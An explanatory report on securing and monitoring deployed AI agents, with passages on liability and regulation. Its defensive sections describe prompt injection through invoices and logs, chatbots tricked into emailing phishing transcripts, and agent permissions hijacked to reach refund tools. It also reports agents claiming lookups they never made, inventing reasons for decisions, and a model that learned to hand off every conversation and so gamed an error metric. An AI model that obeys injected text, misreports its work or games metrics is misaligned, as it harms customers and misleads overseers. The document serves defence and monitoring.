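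### Whether filtering is enough

In guidance written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends filters for prompt injection, but says that controls on inputs can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and advises companies to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

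The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's September update of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) repeats this advice. Read strictly, the advice would rule out even an agent that tells customers where their parcels are, since a delivery address is personal data. Many companies already use agents for more than the advice allows, which makes the limits on their agents' permissions more important.

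Filters can still stop crude attacks with little overhead. Sierra reports that its filter can detect attacks spread over several messages and has become more accurate, but gives no figures. Filters also block harmless messages. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a test set of harmless requests that contain words typical of attacks. In alert triage, deleting suspicious text could destroy evidence, because an instruction to the agent in a log is a strong sign of an intruder. The filter should send that alert to an analyst with the text intact.

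### Giving the agent only the permissions it needs

Least privilege means giving an agent no more access than its task requires. The agent can use only what the company has explicitly allowed, and code blocks everything else. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute recommend this approach and regard prompt instructions as mere suggestions.

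David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion between two developers. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. This restricts some functions much more than others.

| | Possible author of the text | What the agent may do under the rule | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | The customer | Show and change what the customer could on the website | Exceptions that only staff may grant |
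| Audits and soft audits | A supplier | Record the invoice and flag problems | Automatic payment |
| Alert triage | An intruder | Gather evidence for an analyst | Closing alerts and locking accounts without an analyst |

The Record quotes an acknowledgement that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Customer-service agents would lose little, because most customers only want to do things the website would let them do themselves. A security team without night staff would lose much more. It could make an exception for mild actions, such as ending a session, but not for closing alerts, because an intruder may want the alert closed.

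Permissions can also become too broad over time. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a support agent checks its permissions only when it starts and keeps relying on that result. An attacker takes over a scheduling component and uses it to reach the billing and refund agents. Checking permissions before every sensitive call prevents this, but adds a short delay and makes the agent depend on another service being available.

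### Checking identity outside the model

A customer who writes "I am the account holder" has not proved it, however convincing the message. After the customer logs in, code rather than the model should add the account number to each tool call. If the model can't choose the account number, no message can make it open another customer's account.

Attackers can also misuse actions that look harmless, such as emailing a chat transcript. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some of the chatbots emailed transcripts without properly checking who had asked, so a stranger could get a company to send phishing emails from its own address. Code that sends transcripts only to the address on the customer's account prevents this.

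Strict identity checks turn away some honest customers, such as someone who has lost the phone she uses to log in. Staff then need a separate way to identify her, and it should be as strict as the login, because a thief will also claim to have lost a phone.

### Separating reading from acting

A company can give the job of reading outside text to a component that has no power to act. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend separate roles for this, which they call reader and actuator. For an invoice, the process could work like this:

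1. A model without any tools reads the invoice and fills in fixed fields for the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount.
2. Code rejects any value of the wrong type, such as a sentence in the amount field.
3. Code compares the values with the purchase order and takes the supplier's bank account from the company's own records.
4. The component that prepares the payment receives only the checked fields and never sees the invoice.

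An instruction hidden in the invoice can't reach the payment component because there is no field for it. The invoice can still pass on a false amount, so the amount still needs to be compared with the purchase order. Adding a free-text field for comments would let hidden instructions reach the payment component again.

Fixed fields also lose information the designers did not expect, such as a customer's report of an electric shock. A yes-or-no field for "a person should read this" would flag such a message without passing on its text, though manipulated messages could then waste some staff time.

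*CapLite* (2026) tested eight small models with a mediator, a component that sits between the model and its tools and keeps values found in outside text out of sensitive fields. When the mediator was removed, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, including at least one against every model. The agents completed 25.6% of ordinary tasks with the mediator and 5.6 percentage points more without it, so using it lost them about 18% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. More capable models may lose a smaller share.

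A stricter design fixes the sequence of tool calls before any model reads outside text. This suits refunds, where the steps are usually the same, but not alert triage, where the result of one search determines the next. A security agent can instead choose its searches as it goes, using tools that only read data, and pick its verdict from a short list. An intruder's text may still influence that verdict, because these limits protect the company's systems but not the agent's judgement.

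A company can test a design by giving the agent the same invoice with and without a planted instruction and comparing what it does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* defines security similarly, by comparing an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text.

### Fixed limits and confirmation through another channel

Payout limits enforced in code cap the loss even if an attacker controls the agent completely. Suppose a shop lets its agent pay out at most £100 per order and £2,000 a day. An attacker who goes unnoticed for a three-day weekend can take at most £6,000. On an ordinary day, when honest customers claim £1,600, the daily limit doesn't affect them. But if a warehouse fire leads to £10,000 of valid claims in one day, £8,000 of them have to wait for staff. An attacker could also use up the daily total on purpose, so the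 shop needs a lower limit for each customer as well.

A security team needs similar limits on how many accounts its agent may lock in an hour. Otherwise, an intruder could get the agent to lock out the people who would respond to the attack.

A company can have its agents ask for confirmation before taking actions that are rare and hard to reverse. In August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announced that Agentforce's standard actions for cancelling orders, resetting passwords and changing contact details would require a person's confirmation. Salesforce acknowledged that its agents would ask for confirmation more often. It left companies to set up the same protection for actions they had built themselves.

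Confirmation works only if the request reaches the right person. If a thief is writing to the agent, a request sent in the same chat goes to the thief, so the company should send it to the phone number or email address it had on file before the conversation began. Likewise, if an invoice contains new bank details, an employee should call the supplier on the number in the company's records, not the one on the invoice. At ten minutes per call, 40 such changes a month would take almost seven hours, and some suppliers would get their money later.

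Code, rather than the agent, should write the confirmation request from the actual tool call, because a manipulated agent may describe a change of bank details as a routine update. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Keeping the list of those actions short limits approval fatigue.

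## Monitoring agents after release

To notice that an agent has been refusing valid refunds, a shop has to record what happens in each case and find out how the case ended. Limits on payments cap the loss from a manipulated agent, but they don't help the shop detect wrongly refused refunds.

### What to record for each case

The table shows a record for the £240 coffee machine refund.

| What to record | In the coffee machine case | What it helps to explain |
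|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's message, photograph and account number | Whether the agent misread the request |
| Versions | The model, the prompt and the policy in force that day | Whether errors began with a change |
| Documents retrieved | The policy passages the search returned | Whether the agent had the right rule |
| Tool calls | Each request and its result, including failures | What the agent did |
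| Check results | The second model's verdict and any objection | Whether a check missed the error or caused it |
| Human decisions | Who approved the refund, and what they saw | Whether the employee had the facts |
| Outcome | The payment, any reversal and later contacts | Whether the case was solved |

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose records let staff trace a wrong answer to the router, the search or the final decision. The records feed review queues and repeat tests, but they never change the agent's rules automatically.

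Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a similar process for a food-delivery company's agent. Where possible, they replay a failed case and change the model, the instructions or the tools one at a time. They retrain the model only on failures it caused, because otherwise it might learn to work around a broken tool. They also judge each case by the policy that applied when it happened. Refusing a return on day 20 is correct under a 14-day rule but not a 30-day one, so reviewers need a record of the policy version to tell whether the decision was right.

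These records contain personal data. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, that logs every tool call but masks sensitive fields, restricts access to the logs and limits how long they are kept. Masking can hide evidence a reviewer needs, such as the address the agent sent a new card to. To reduce this problem, code can record whether the address matched the one on file.

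A reviewer can ask an agent why it refused a refund, but should treat the answer as a clue and compare it with the tool calls in the record. The model answers by generating plausible text, so it can invent a reason, just as some agents report lookups they never made, and it may give a different reason if asked again.

### Solved or abandoned

When a conversation ends without reaching a person, the customer may have got an answer or given up. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared a new agent with an older scripted bot that answered the same kind of questions, about referral bonuses, at the company T-Tech. In a randomised test with about 35,000 conversations, the agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without a person, compared with 63.3% for the bot.

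But 39.8% of the agent's conversations were followed by another contact within five days. If the two rates cover the same conversations, between 41% and 60% ended without a person or a further contact. The rates alone can't narrow this range. Some of the customers who came back may have had a new question.

The agent's advantage over the bot also shrank when the researchers counted repeat contacts over a longer period. Its repeat-contact rate was 5.2 percentage points lower than the bot's after two days but only 2.9 points lower after five. A company that stops counting after a day or two may therefore overestimate the improvement.

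Other measures have different gaps.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Closed without a person | Customers who gave up |
| Customer ratings | Most customers (only about 9% gave a rating in the agent's half of the T-Tech test) |
| Repeat contacts | Customers who left for good |
| Reversed refunds and corrected changes | Mistakes that nobody noticed, such as overpayments |
| Later complaints and disputed card payments | Recent cases, because these may arrive weeks later |

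A company should combine these measures and count contacts through every channel. Wilkinson (2026), in *The CX AI Risk Most Teams Still Cannot See*, points out that a customer who abandons a chat and then phones has only moved the work to the phone line.

### Targets and fees that reward the wrong result

If managers reward an agent's team for keeping customers away from staff, the team has a reason to make staff hard to reach. Rewarding customer satisfaction with the agent creates the opposite incentive, because, as Gupta and colleagues note, a company can usually raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to staff and leaving the agent with easy ones.

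In an extreme case, one training method that Jiang and colleagues tried accidentally taught their model to hand conversations to a person in the first turn. Reviewers confirmed errors in 1.88% of this model's test conversations, slightly fewer than the 1.97% for the version the company deployed, so a manager who looked only at the error rate would have chosen it. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the deployed version.

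Fees can create similar incentives. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its agent Fin resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help, even if she is frustrated. Intercom cancels the charge if she returns to the same conversation, and doesn't charge if she asks for a person.

If Intercom bills a shop for 6,000 resolutions in a month, but 1,500 of those customers had given up, the shop pays $5,940 for 4,500 solved cases, or $1.32 each. Paying per resolution is still better than paying per message, because the vendor earns nothing when a customer says the answer didn't help. A contract could also cancel the charge if the customer contacts the company again about the same problem within a week, through any channel.

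### How many conversations to read

Outcome measures miss errors that customers don't notice, so people also have to read conversations. Suppose a company handles 5,000 chats a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, such as showing a customer someone else's order. The chance that a random sample of 200 chats contains at least one of these errors is

**1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%**

Reviewers would find no serious errors on more than four days out of five. A day with no errors found is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, by the same bound that applies to tests without a failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 chats, which takes 15 days at 200 a day. The agent would have made about 75 serious errors by then.

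Random samples measure common errors much better than rare ones. In the first weeks after T-Tech released its agent, assessors found errors of some kind in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations. A random sample of that size would put the true rate within about half a percentage point. The rate in the earlier trial was 9.3%, but Stoianov and colleagues caution that the two samples may have contained different kinds of cases.

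Reviewers can find more of the rare errors by concentrating on risky chats, such as those with large refunds, changed login details or repeat contacts. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 daily chats fall into this group and contain three of the five serious errors. A model could also read every chat and pass suspicious ones to staff. The last row of the table is for a model assumed to flag 80% of chats with serious errors and 2% of the rest.

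| Method | Chats people read per day | Serious errors found per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 0.2 |
| 100 random chats and 100 risky ones | 200 | 1.3 |
| Everything a reviewing model flags | About 104 | 4 |

The model finds the most errors for the least human work, but it still misses one a day and may miss the same kind every time, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. A random sample of 200 unflagged chats would contain one of these missed errors about once every 24 days. That is slow, but random sampling can reveal errors that the model doesn't detect and that the people who wrote the list of risks didn't expect. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, which a sample of risky chats can't provide.

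Jiang and colleagues combine the approaches. A model first scores conversations for suspicion. The most suspicious ones then get a detailed review, along with some borderline, low-scoring and rare ones. The reviewing model is different from the agent and isn't shown which version of the agent wrote the replies. An independent review has to confirm each failure. They treat the resulting error rate as a lower bound because many conversations never get the detailed review.

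### Checking the reviewing model

The 80% in the table is an assumption that a company can test only against human judgements. At Nubank, three analysts labelled conversations and explained their decisions, and Gupta and colleagues compared the majority's labels with a model's. One model judge, which assessed how the agent verified customers' input, matched the majority's label 69% of the time when given brief handwritten instructions. A judge that always gave the more common label would have matched it 78% of the time.

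An automated method then used the analysts' explanations to rewrite the instructions, and accuracy rose to 89%. The test contained only about 27 conversations, so the judge got three more right than it would have by always giving the most common answer. Another judge, which assessed how the agent checked delivery data, reached only 73% with its improved instructions. People would need to confirm the flags from both judges.

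Human review needs safeguards too. At T-Tech, assessors read a shuffled random sample of conversations from all versions, without knowing which version had produced each one. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. Using five assessors per conversation is expensive, so a smaller company could use two and ask a third only when they disagree.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, lists how to balance automated and human review as an open question. Rao, Keller and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the report and found no generally trusted standards for monitoring. Companies therefore have to set their own review rates, and it is better to base these on the harm a missed error would do than to review a fixed percentage of chats.

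### Releasing a new version in stages

A new version can first draft replies that no customer sees, then handle a small share of real conversations. Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5%. The old version handles the rest at the same time, so a bad week for deliveries affects both and doesn't distort the comparison.

A small first stage limits the damage from common failures but provides little evidence about rare ones. If the new version handles 1% of 5,000 chats a day, it will take 60 days to reach the 3,000 chats needed for a 95% chance of observing an error that occurs once in 1,000 chats. The company can therefore let the agent answer more chats quickly while withholding its permission to make payments.

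T-Tech gave four candidate agents 10% of traffic each for nine days, then gave the winner 45% for eight days. T-Tech's limit was critical errors in under 5% of reviewed cases, and the winner made them in 0.7%. The agent could only look up information, and a 5% limit would be far too high for an agent that changes login details.

The live trial also showed that an earlier test was misleading. In that test, one candidate's replies matched the staff's answers better than the eventual winner's in 74% of the comparisons with a clear result. But in the trial it closed only 78.6% of conversations without a person, compared with 84.4% for the winner, and saved 11% of staff time per customer, compared with 29%. At Nubank, by contrast, versions that failed fewer tests before release also tended to get better customer ratings. One likely reason is that Nubank tested for specific failures, such as not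 checking the delivery data, while T-Tech measured how closely replies resembled the staff's.

### Stopping, rolling back and retesting

Some failures need a response before a reviewer can look at them. If a shop's agent normally pays about 200 refunds a day, code could suspend payments when the day's count reaches 300, since ordinary variation would almost never push it that high. The agent can keep answering questions while staff look for the cause. Sudden increases in failed tool calls, blocked proposals or requests for a person could also trigger a halt.

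Rolling back means returning to an earlier version. Because an old prompt may not work with a new model, the company should restore the model, prompt, tools and policy documents together, unless the policy itself has changed. A rollback doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid, but the records show which customers were affected. Rolling back may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model, so the company needs a tested substitute.

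Nubank repeats its full set of tests before it changes models. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the new model did not look up customer data before it answered, because the prompt had never explicitly told it to. After they added one instruction, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on every test except conciseness. Without the retest, customers might have received answers that were not based on their records.

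A policy change can also make the tests wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore generate new test cases whenever the policy changes, then keep them fixed so that every candidate is tested on the same ones. The reviewing model's instructions also need to be updated to match the new policy.

### Why three quarters of companies reported a rollback

Sinch (2026), which sells infrastructure for customer messaging, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers at large organisations in ten countries in January and February. It reported that 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-communication agent because of a governance failure. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 31% cited exposure of customer data as the reason, 22% cited invented answers, 16% cited a lack of records for an audit and 4% cited something else.

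The 74% may be a share of all enterprises, according to the press release, or only of those that had deployed an agent, according to Sinch's website. Only 62% of respondents had an agent in use. The figure also counts a brief return to an earlier version the same as a permanent shutdown, so it doesn't show how many companies gave up on agents.

The share was even higher, at 81%, among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature. Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, offered two possible explanations. The agents may be unreliable in ways that safeguards don't fix, or companies with better monitoring may notice more failures and stop the agent sooner. Technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders (77% compared with 69%), which fits the second explanation, since technical leaders are more likely to know about rollbacks. Some companies may also have built strong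 safeguards only after a failure.

Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that poor infrastructure is the underlying problem. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. But Sinch also found that 90% of decision-makers were confident and that confidence was not associated with fewer failures, so the correlation is weak evidence that better infrastructure would prevent rollbacks.

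To separate the two readings, someone would have to review random conversations from both groups of companies by the same standard. A single company can run a simpler check on its own monitoring by recording who noticed each serious error first. If customers usually notice errors before the monitoring detects them, the monitoring is too weak, even if the company has never rolled back an agent. Managers should not set a target for fewer rollbacks, because staff could meet it by leaving a faulty agent running.

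## Who is responsible when an agent gets it wrong

A company's records can show where an error began, but not who should pay for it. Several organisations may have contributed to one wrong answer, and the customer usually deals with only one of them.

### One wrongly promised refund

Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days to return a product. On day 40, a customer asks whether she can still send back a £240 coffee machine that she doesn't like. The shop's agent replies that she has 60 days and will get her money back. She pays £15 for postage and buys a different machine, and then the shop refuses the refund. The agent had taken the 60 days from last year's Christmas offer, which nobody had removed from the documents it searches.

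| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and the published warnings about its limits | That the model sometimes trusts an outdated document, but not what this shop's policy was |
| Platform vendor | The search, the default checks and the records | How often its search returns outdated documents for all its customers |
| Shop | The documents, the agent's permissions, the tests and the staffing | That the Christmas offer had ended |
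| Supervising employee | Whether to step in | The correct deadline, but not that the agent had got it wrong, unless she read that conversation |
| Customer | Whether to look up the terms herself | What the shop had told her |

The shop could have prevented this error most easily, by deleting one page. But the vendor would be to blame if the shop had deleted the page and the vendor's search had kept an old copy, or if the vendor had switched, without telling the shop, to a model that ignores dates.

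The employee could not delete the page, and she probably did not choose how many conversations to supervise at once, but she is easy to blame if her name is on the case.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada lost a case about a similar promise, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. On the day in November 2022 when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

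Moffatt bought two tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

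Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know which part of the website to trust. Air Canada's last defence relied on its contract terms, but the airline never submitted them.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, so by its own itemised figures the damages should have been $670.88.

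The ruling is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and one law scholar considered its analysis rather superficial (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). A lawyer described it as an incremental development of the law (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). An employee represented Air Canada and filed little evidence, so a company that submitted its contract terms as evidence might do better. The airline also did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not consider whether a vendor should share the cost.

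The chatbot in this case only answered questions. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, the customer has not relied on a misleading statement, so she would need a different claim, such as breach of contract. A customer who had tricked an agent into promising a refund would also struggle to show that she reasonably relied on the promise.

Under the tribunal's reasoning, the shop would probably be liable for the coffee machine, but not necessarily for £240. Damages for misrepresentation put the customer in the position she would have been in without the wrong answer. Without that answer, she would have kept the first machine, so the shop might return that machine and pay for her postage and any loss on the second.

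### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives different duties to providers and deployers. Providers develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use a system under their authority. A shop that buys a finished chatbot is normally a deployer, while one that builds its own is both. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), employees who follow the company's instructions are not separate deployers. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

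Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither a notice in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "assistant" is enough. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the European Commission expects some riskier uses, including complaints handling, to need reminders.

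This rule doesn't cover a tool that only helps staff write their replies, but a company can't avoid the rule just by giving an employee the option to step in. In audit and security work, the rule doesn't cover background calls between agents when the output isn't meant to reach a person. It can cover an agent that an auditor or analyst questions directly.

Telling the coffee machine customer that an AI had written the answer would not have saved her much trouble, because she still would not have known that the answer was wrong.

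The Act sets stricter requirements, including human oversight, for uses it classes as high-risk. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in its Annex III, but an amending law postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, companies therefore don't yet have to meet these requirements for their customer-service, audit or security agents.

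Annex III of the EU AI Act covers eight areas, including employment, essential services such as credit, and critical infrastructure. For credit, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, exclude systems used only for customer service or for detecting financial fraud, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. For employment, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists performance monitoring as high-risk. Under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

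Applied to the three functions, these distinctions give roughly the following classes.

| Use | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about orders and paying refunds | Not high-risk |
| Deciding whether a customer may buy on credit | High-risk |
| Searching the accounts for double payments | Not high-risk |
| Scoring sales staff from their recorded calls | High-risk |
| Sorting security alerts | Not high-risk, unless the company also uses the results to assess its staff |

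A soft audit's risk class under the Act can change with how its results are used, even if the software stays the same. For example, an agent that checks whether sales calls included a required warning may be low-risk until a manager uses its results to decide on promotions.

Adding a person to approve the agent's decisions does not take a use out of the high-risk class. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* explains that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and oversight is a duty that comes with the high-risk label. *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft guidelines, reports that a vendor also can't avoid the label by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation promotes them.

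### Laws that give customers access to a person

California has gone further than the EU for large companies. On 28 September 2026, its governor signed a law on customer-service chatbots (reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026) that applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like most Californian laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

Such a business may not present a chatbot as human. During business hours, it must give customers a simple way to ask for a person and make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep the total waiting time under an hour. The time limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

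Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who never reaches a person can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If a court counts a badly designed phone menu as one violation, the penalty is trivial for a company of this size, but if it counts each customer separately, the penalties for 1,000 customers could reach almost $10 million.

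Business groups opposed the bill. In June, CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) argued that the bill would raise costs and might make service worse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), written by the legislature's analysts, was less sympathetic and said of chatbots that "everybody hates them". Klarna's customers reportedly rated its assistant as highly as human staff, which is one reason to doubt that claim.

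The objection about cost is more serious. When a warehouse fire left a shop's seven employees with a queue that would take 37 working hours to clear, they could not have given everyone an appointment within one business day. The law excuses a business in unforeseen circumstances beyond its control, which probably include a fire but not a queue that is always too long because the company has too few staff.

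Other laws are narrower or less specific:

- A Californian law in force since 1 January 2026 requires food-delivery platforms to give refunds to the original payment method, and to provide a person when automation can't solve the problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.
- California's privacy rules will require notice and an opt-out from 1 January 2027 for chatbots that replace human decision-making within the rules' scope, as the legal guide *AI Chatbots* explains.
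- Spain has passed a law that requires large companies to answer service calls within three minutes and forbids them to rely only on automated systems (Contact Center Pipeline's *Your Bot Just Became a Legal Problem* describes both rules).
- The EU has no general right to a person. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that a chatbot can't be a trader's only contact channel, and that a planned Digital Fairness Act might add such a right.

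Reaching a person does not guarantee that the person can fix the problem. The Californian chatbot law defines a customer service agent as a human who provides service or support, and does not require that human to have the authority to pay a refund. A company could connect every caller within 15 minutes to someone who can only repeat what the chatbot said.

### The auditor's signature

In a statutory audit, the auditor remains responsible for the signed opinion whatever tool the team used, as the FRC's guidance makes clear. Deloitte likewise had to answer for the invented references in its report for the Australian government, although it had used another company's model.

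It is reasonable to hold auditors responsible for an agent's errors because they can act on their doubts. They can demand more evidence, stop using a tool or refuse to sign. An employee who approves 50 refunds an hour has none of these options, and holding her responsible for the agent's errors would not reduce them. A company that wants similar accountability should name a manager who can read the agent's records, change its permissions and switch it off.

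### How contracts and fees divide the risk

A company that has to pay a customer may be able to recover the money from its vendor, depending on their contract. If the vendor's fees depend on results, the vendor takes on some of the risk that the agent achieves nothing, but very little of the risk that it does harm.

Intercom charges $0.99 per resolved conversation, so it would be paid for the wrong promise if the coffee machine customer took the answer and left. Even if Intercom cancelled the charge, the shop would save only 99 cents, while the mistake may cost it a hundred times as much.

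Limits on liability matter more. Suppose a shop pays about $71,000 a year for 6,000 resolutions a month, and its contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If one conversation in 100 contains a wrong promise that costs the shop $200, the shop loses $144,000 a year. It would bear about half of that loss even if the vendor had caused every error.

A better contract would make each party responsible for what it controls. The vendor would pay for errors caused by its search or by an unannounced change of model, and the shop would pay for errors in its own documents. The shop also needs a right to the full records, including after the contract ends, because without them it can't prove which kind of error occurred.

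EU law supports this kind of exchange, but only for high-risk systems. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a system it bought. The original provider must then tell the buyer about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so many providers will probably specify this.

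### Whether the deployer should bear the whole loss

Making the company that deploys an agent liable is simple for customers, who would otherwise have to find out whether a wrong answer came from the shop, the vendor or the model developer. The company also chose what the agent may do, knows its own policies and keeps the savings. If it did not have to pay for its customers' losses, it could give the agent cases in which customers lose more than the company saves. A model developer can't check the return policies of thousands of shops, and if it had to pay for their mistakes, it might raise its prices or forbid such uses.

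But some errors can be prevented cheaply only by the vendor. Suppose a fault in a vendor's search makes the agent wrongly promise a customer $200 once in every 1,000 conversations, and 100 shops each have 6,000 conversations a month. Each shop loses $14,400 a year, and together they lose $1.44 million. Fixing the search would cost $50,000. No single shop would pay that much, even if it had access to the vendor's code, and the shops may not know that they share the problem. If the vendor had to bear even 4% of the losses, it would save money by fixing the fault.

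These arguments are compatible if the company pays the customer in full and then recovers a share from whoever controlled the fault. A bank can negotiate a contract that allows this, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. The shop would therefore benefit most from a law that made vendors disclose known failures in ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. It would still have difficulty proving the vendor's fault, because it may not be able to reproduce the error.
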